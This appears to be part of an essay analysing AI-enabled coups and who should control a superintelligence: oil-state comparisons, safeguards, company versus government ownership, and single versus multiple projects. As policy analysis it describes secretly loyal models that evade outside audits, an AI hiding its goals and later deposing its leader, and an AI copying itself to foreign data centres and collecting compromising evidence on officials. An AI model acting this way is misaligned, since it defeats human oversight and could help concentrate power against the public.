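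Political scientists have studied this problem in oil states for decades. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research arguing that countries with oil are more likely to have autocratic governments, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Norway is an important exception. It remains a democracy, and when Drago and Laine wrote, it had saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil money, over $300,000 for each citizen. They attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service Norway had before it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

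One reader commented that two of the examples in *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work *The Intelligence Curse* uses, think rulers such as Oman's spent money on the public because they feared a revolt.

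If this explanation is right, a ruler with AI-run police and autonomous weapons would have much less reason to be generous, because a revolt would no longer be a serious threat. Citizens of a democracy could still use their votes to demand a large share of the income from AI, as Norwegians did with oil, provided that elections could still remove the government. The slower route is therefore most dangerous when combined with an executive coup.

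A summary from Princeton University describes a model with similar results, in which regions with educated people and strong social ties before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse. But even a diversified economy can become dependent on one resource after a shock and may not recover when conditions improve. AI could be such a shock for every economy, including those that oil never affected.

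The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. A country that finds oil can sell it for decades, but an AI developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, who may push its profits down. This matters less if one government controls the only superintelligence. The reader who criticised the Norwegian example also thinks the story assumes that progress stops when AI can do every job but isn't yet dangerous. If AI keeps improving, people might lose control of it before any government could live off its income.

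### Safeguards and who would have to accept them

The proposals differ in whom they would restrain, and most of them need the consent of somebody who would lose power.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Illegal orders to AI officials and soldiers | Developers, and Congress if it is to be compulsory |
| Equal access to AI | One party or branch having far better advice than the others | Whoever controls the model, including the president in a state project |
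| Shared approval of the AI's rules and major orders | One person changing whom the AI obeys or commanding a large robot force alone | The president, the military and probably Congress |
| Independent audit | Hidden loyalties and secret changes to the rules | Developers, who must open their records, and officials, who must give auditors security clearance |
| Several AI suppliers | One corrupted system spreading through the whole state | The Pentagon and other agencies that buy AI |

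A law-following AI would make the most difference where human officials now refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing AI agents before the government uses them. They also suggest that courts could cancel decisions made by agents that don't follow the law, and that Congress could require the government to run AI only on chips that accept certified agents. A complete ban on government AI would be simpler, but citizens would lose its benefits and officials might need AI to supervise the AI of private companies. Participants at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter human officials.

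The hardest problem is deciding who interprets the law. The AI could try to predict what a court would decide, ignoring the possibility of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The president also has legal authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and might argue that Congress can't require AI to disagree with him. Giving judges the last word is also risky because one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to several judges chosen at random from around the country.

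Forethought finds a similar problem with rules that developers write. If an AI follows what the developers intended, they could have secret intentions. If it follows a committee's interpretation, the committee could use the AI to seize power. If it relies only on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought therefore recommends testing the rules and the AI against a huge number of strange and controversial cases before a real crisis.

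A law-following AI can't protect democracy from a bad law, and participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that it might also enforce good laws too strictly. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and societies rely on some laws going unenforced. In his AXRP interview, Davidson agreed that AI could make a country too stable. The United States exists because its founders broke British law, and an army of strictly law-following robots would presumably have stopped them.

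Developers already have rules against this kind of misuse. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far AI models will help users shift power, notes that Anthropic prohibits help with illegitimate concentrations of power and OpenAI prohibits the erosion of civic participation. But governments can pressure the companies that write these rules. *Position* (2026) points out that China has strict laws on what AI may produce, and the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity. Developers could use the same training methods that make a model refuse a president's illegal orders to make it refuse legal requests from the opposition.

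Equal access would prevent the partisan favouritism that the Center for American Progress warned about in 2026. Forethought would share AI that is good at strategy with the public where possible, and otherwise with staff, auditors, both elected branches and all the major parties. It would share AI that designs weapons less widely, and would require several government bodies to oversee its use. It would give hacking ability first to the people who defend important networks. Each of these arrangements increases the chance of a leak to terrorists or foreign spies. Forethought considers exclusive access for one person the worst choice, because it creates a very high risk of a coup.

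An army could share command of autonomous weapons by putting each officer in charge of a small group of them, so that a general could use many only with the officers' cooperation. Or it could require several senior people to approve a large operation, with a court able to veto it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens and should have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Shared approval protects democracy only if the approvers are independent of one another. The fictional Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has the same weakness.

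Auditors need extensive access to be useful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who worked only from outside mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted in models, while checks of the training data found them reliably. A single state project would make auditing harder, because its AI could be so far ahead that no outsider could test it properly. With two independent developers, each could check the other's models. Davidson imagines a robot that runs on OpenAI's system but that Anthropic's system can shut down.

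Once a government is using the AI, the developer may see little of how officials use it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data, and that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to monitor that use themselves. Auditors would therefore need the right to examine how officials use the AI as well as how the company trained it. Congress could pass a bill giving them that right, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

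A president who planned a coup would oppose nearly all of these measures. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many leaders seize power only when an easy opportunity appears, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Nobody yet knows who will be in office when superintelligence arrives, which gives both parties a reason to agree on limits now. That reason weakens as the technology gets closer and one party expects to control it. Leaders could also misuse the safeguards. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *AI-enabled coups* describes how leaders could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies.

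### Reasons for doubt

Institutions have time to adapt if automation is gradual. Armies already worry about spies and sabotage, and they buy equipment from many companies. Davidson accepts that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, and that one person might find it very hard to make them all secretly loyal. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup using secretly loyal systems would work, but it is less reassuring if a president demands obedience openly and writes it into every contract. Institutions have also failed to stop leaders in Venezuela and elsewhere who undermined democracy without AI.

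Citizens would have AI too. Opposition parties could use it to challenge unlawful orders, journalists to search public records, and voters to check what the government told them. As long as open models stay close behind the leading ones, a president might never have much better advice than his opponents. But this would help only while political disputes were settled by arguments, evidence and votes. An opposition party couldn't install its own AI in the army's robots or use it to make legally binding decisions. Citizens' AI would be of little use against an obedient force, so they would need to use it to stop the government from acquiring one.

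Secrets are also hard to keep in companies whose employees talk to friends and move to competitors. If a laboratory asked its staff to help with a coup, somebody would probably tell the press. This protection would weaken if AI replaced most of the staff. It also wouldn't stop a president who claimed to be following the law, since he wouldn't need secrecy.

A cautious leader might also hesitate because an AI that can hide its loyalty from auditors might hide its real goals from the leader too. Relying on it to seize power would be a great risk. Davidson doesn't expect this to deter everyone, because a leader could mistakenly trust the tests. The coup would then still remove the checks on the leader's power, and the AI might later remove the leader as well.

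## A government compared with a company in command

Aschenbrenner thinks an obedient superintelligence would be more dangerous under the unelected chief executive of the company that built it than under a president, even if a president could use it to end democracy. To compare the two, suppose that an American company builds the world's only superintelligence and is a year ahead of everyone else. The AI does whatever the person or body at the top of its chain of command wants. In one version the company keeps it, and in the other the US government takes it over on the day it is finished.

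### The same year under two owners

| | The company | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders | The chief executive, supervised by a board | The president, through officials whom the president can mostly dismiss |
| What law binds them | Ordinary civil and criminal law, plus any rules for AI | The constitution and statutes, though legal immunity blocks many lawsuits |
| Who can remove them | The board, or shareholders with enough votes | Voters every four years, or Congress by impeachment |
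| What they want | Profit, and whatever else the founders care about | Security, economic growth and re-election |
| Who shares the gains | Shareholders, customers and, through taxes, the public | Whoever Congress and the president choose |
| What they keep secret | Their methods and the model weights | Methods, weights and possibly the whole project |
| How foreign states react | They buy access, invest, regulate or complain to Washington | They bargain, spy or prepare sabotage |

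If the lead lasts only a year, it matters a great deal how quickly somebody can remove the person in charge. That year could fall entirely between two presidential elections. Congress can impeach a president, but conviction takes two thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted a president. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but OpenAI's board had to take Altman back in 2023 after most of the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive with a superintelligence wouldn't need the staff's support and might ignore the board.

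The government would also gain more from the lead than a company would. It already has an army, intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers under contract, and it could use the AI in all of them at once. A company would have to persuade, pay or deceive other people before it could use force.

Foreigners would probably benefit more from the AI in that year if the company kept it and could sell to them. But foreign governments might see little difference between company and government ownership. After Anthropic's foreign users were cut off in June 2026, Beijing would have good reason to treat a leading American company's AI as the American government's.

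### The case for each

The simplest argument for the state is that voters elect the president. A superintelligence with a one-year lead would give its owner political power, which companies have no mandate to exercise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, adds that corporate boards were not designed to control political power and have not been tested at it. A chief executive could outwit the board or make a deal with the largest shareholders. Even if the board kept control, the AI would answer to those shareholders, who are a small part of society. A constitutional government at least has courts, a legislature and elections.

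The state is also the only body that may lawfully use force. A company would be committing a crime if it defended a data centre against foreign commandos, or shut down another laboratory that was about to release something catastrophic. Leaving such decisions to a government keeps them with people who already have to account for their use of force.

The weakness in this case is that the state would combine superintelligence with the force it already has. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of the note, MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that governments face fewer checks than companies do. One reader objected that democracies have worked only when elected leaders couldn't seize so much power so quickly.

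If one company has the only superintelligence, it has no equal competitor and its customers have nowhere comparable to go. The usual case for companies is that there are several of them, that customers can leave a bad one, and that none has an army. The first two advantages depend on no company getting that far ahead, so they are reasons to prevent it.

A company's lack of an army would still matter, although a superintelligence that could hack weapons systems or build robots might partly make up for it. As long as the government can still arrest the company's executives, power is divided between the two. Bostrom describes this as a kind of dual veto, because a plan would have to be acceptable to both. A national project would need only the government's approval.

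### Should there be one Western project or several?

Whether companies can check one another depends on how many there are. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the US government merged all the Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. They don't count strict regulation as centralisation if several companies still train their own models. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might centralise the projects in this way under the Defense Production Act.

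A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some of the pressure to be careful, because competitors have reasons to expose faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and build AI that customers can trust. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could prevent much of the remaining harm from competition.

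They are less sure about the race with China. A project with all the country's compute might build a longer lead and use it to pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if Washington had set up the project to beat China, pausing would be politically hard even with time to spare.

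Some critics oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best AI to anyone. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, since one president would have to deal with them all. The government could require the project to share its models with private companies, or forbid it to lobby politicians and invest in the media. But a single project would provide good AI only as long as officials kept the sharing rule, while competing companies do so because they would otherwise lose customers.

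A single project could make theft more or less likely. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would attract more determined attacks, and probably earlier ones. It might also grow so large that it became harder to protect. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a national project of 1,000 people would have more than three times as many people who could leak its secrets as three companies of 100 people each would have in total.

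Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but guess that it would be bad. They expect how well a project is designed to matter more than how many projects there are. Their guess rests partly on putting the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if one project could be made secure but several could not.

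They don't think economics will force all the companies to merge. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. To keep one project from pulling far ahead, the government could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. The leader would remain very powerful, but it would be much less likely to gain a decisive advantage.

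### Objections to several projects

One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws. If each project had a 5% chance of producing a disastrous AI, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14% with three projects and 26% with six.

This calculation assumes that the projects fail independently and that a good AI can't stop a bad one. Davidson and Hadshar replied that one responsible laboratory could make all the others safer by sharing a reliable method of alignment, or by proving that the usual training methods are dangerous. They also feared a misaligned AI with no rivals more than one surrounded by powerful, trustworthy systems. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson and Hadshar's reply seems stronger for today's AI than for superintelligence,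 and they conceded that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

The reader made a similar calculation about theft, with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, and a 33% chance with each of three companies, the chance of stealing at least one of the companies' models is

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

For the three companies to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep its chance of theft to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson replied that security only has to be good enough, and expected the government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. If they are right, the risk of theft is a reason to limit the number of companies but not to merge them all.

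Another reader wanted to compare projects at the same level of ability rather than on the same date. A national project might build a dangerous model sooner, but it would guard that model better than a company would guard an equally dangerous one a year later. The authors thought China would still try harder to steal from the national project, because Beijing would see the project as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive.

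Several readers doubted that a single project would be faster. One blamed decades of slow progress in fusion power on governments that put most of their money into a single design and neglected alternatives, though others thought fusion had mainly been waiting for better magnets and materials. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on a forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, so a sole project would probably be managed less well than the best of several companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed. People who think alignment needs more time might prefer a slow project, unless China used that time to catch up.

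One of the two authors has since become more worried about racing, and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. This seems a sensible compromise for the years before superintelligence. Two developers could inspect each other's models, and the government would have only two sets of weights to protect. Having two projects would help much less if one got a year ahead.

### Open global investment

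Bostrom's open global investment model would leave AGI to companies but spread their ownership around the world. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by their host government, which would promise not to confiscate them. Anyone could buy shares, including foreign governments. Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of the model, and says he is proposing it without being highly convinced of it.

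In Bostrom's main example, an American company lists its shares, and individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds buy them. Even a rival such as China could own a large stake, perhaps up to 20%. The US government could still set safety standards, vet the staff and halt development. Foreign governments could vote their shares, refuse to let the company sell in their countries, or seize any of its data centres on their territory if Washington broke its promises. Bostrom thinks rivals might still build their own AI, but less urgently than if they had no stake in the American company.

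Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any of it, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the company and its foreign shareholders would spread the gains further.

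The comparison works better for money than for power, because founders can control a company while owning little of it. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a share in a special class has 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company's shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. The comparison also obscures who would lose under each arrangement. An American who owns no shares would have a vote in a national project but none in the company. A Norwegian with a pension fund would have no say in the project and a tiny one in the company.

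*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) scores the model against several alternatives. The scores follow Bostrom's opinion where he gives one, and many of the rest are Algon's own judgement.

| | Open global investment with one company | Manhattan-style project |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Low | High |
| Effect on international conflict | Reduces it | Increases it |
| Time to set up | Months | Years |
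| Difficulty of protecting secrets | Medium | Low |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium to high |

The national project does better on secrecy and safety, and the company does better on everything else. But power seems unlikely to be only slightly concentrated if one company has the only superintelligence, however many people own its shares. Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and expects that people will need to rethink government after that.

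Another criticism, which Algon attributes to the writer Wei Dai, is that the model would make founders and early investors rich for taking risks with everyone's lives. Bostrom answers that governments don't tax people for such risks now, and that it might be wrong to punish founders and investors afterwards for responding to existing incentives. He would accept higher taxes on them, but not close to 100%.

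### What shareholders could do about a seizure

The model depends on the government keeping its promise, and Bostrom expects it to be tempted to break it. Arms manufacturers protect themselves by spreading factories across important congressional districts, but an AI company would employ few people, might be blamed for putting many others out of work, and could be making enormous profits. Algon reports that critics doubt the US government can credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Bostrom points out that investors still trust the government enough to buy its bonds. This is weak evidence, because the government would find it harder to borrow if it defaulted, and it might no longer need to borrow if it seized a superintelligence.

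Bostrom therefore suggests ways to make seizing the company less rewarding for the government. The company could put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms operating in unstable countries do, and keep data centres and copies of its weights abroad. A government that seized the company would then not get everything. However, spies would have more places to steal the weights from, and foreign governments might be tempted to seize the copies on their own soil.

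Foreign governments could also hold keys to a kill switch. Each would regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut the machines down, so no single government could stop the company. If Washington seized the data centres, it would risk losing the use of them.

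Such a switch would be most useful as a deterrent. Once soldiers controlled the buildings, engineers might be able to remove the switch, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. Foreign shareholders could then do little except sue in American courts and take over any assets in their own countries. If Washington already relied on the AI for defence, it would also probably refuse to let foreign governments install a switch.

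Bostrom puts more weight on giving powerful people a reason to object. Multinational companies sometimes bring in a prominent local business family as a co-investor when they build in a country with unreliable courts. Similarly, politicians and wealthy investors who owned part of an AI company would lose money if the state confiscated it. This might work, but they would also lose money if the state regulated the company strictly.

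In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, as Bostrom would like. But under that month's export controls, a foreign investor could own part of a company without having access to its most valuable product.

### How one kind of control becomes the other

A company that builds superintelligence may not keep control of it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to step in once it sees how powerful the company is becoming, because the government can monitor the company and has far more force. They would prefer a government project from the beginning to one that officials set up in a hurry and without allies. The US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 makes such an intervention easier to imagine, but none of those companies had a superintelligence to help it resist.

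In the one-year example, the government's chances would get worse as the months passed. On the first day, officials could arrest the executives and take the weights. After six months, the AI might have copied itself to data centres abroad on the company's orders, found evidence that could ruin the officials involved, or won the public over with cheap medicine. Officials would have to act before they could be sure how dangerous the company was.

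Power could also move the other way without a coup. Suppose the army, the tax authorities and the White House relied on the company's superintelligence. The chief executive could threaten to withdraw it, or have it give the president advice that slightly favoured the company. The company would then decide the content of most of the orders the president still signed.

A government that seized the AI might still need some of the company's researchers. If they remained loyal to their old employer, the government would own the nationalised company before it controlled the AI.

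### Whether the first developer would govern the world

If the leader's advantage became large enough, whoever controlled its AI might govern the rest of the world as well as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could become a world government in effect, even if nobody planned it. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It would be up to the board whether to give that power away.

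On one view, a company is the least likely developer to gain command of a superintelligence, because its home government could stop it. A national government has no higher authority that could do the same. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the model's weights, but that might not work if they noticed too late. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop if it included every country in the chip supply chain.

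MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless conclude that the possibility of a world government makes a government project more desirable than a private one, and a project run by several democracies more desirable still. In their rough calculation, if there is a 20% chance that a democratic leader would try to make the project autocratic, requiring four leaders to agree lowers the chance to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

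The calculation assumes that the four leaders' intentions are unrelated, which is doubtful. Similar political movements often rise in several democracies at once, and a powerful member could pressure the others. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note feared that people would come to treat national elections mainly as a way to control the world government, so that one faction could win in many countries. If two of the four leaders always followed a third, the chance of autocracy would be twenty-five times as high, at 4%.

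This conclusion differs from that of the 2024 essay, which Hadshar also co-wrote, because the two address different situations. The essay is about whether to concentrate power when several companies could still compete, and the later note is about who should hold it if one project is going to dominate anyway. Governments could follow both by trying to keep several developers closely matched for as long as they can, and preparing a shared project in case that fails.

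Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in detail a project structured like Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would found the project, and its members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. But changing the AI's basic rules, releasing its weights or deploying it would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

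Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This would be better for them than an American monopoly, though most of the world would still have little say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as unfinished, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue it.

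The allies would need a way to stop the United States from taking everything once the AI worked. Forethought's proposal would give every founder's leadership access to kill switches and divide the encrypted weights among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine. But a data centre has to bring the weights together to run the model, and half of the project's data centres would be on American soil.
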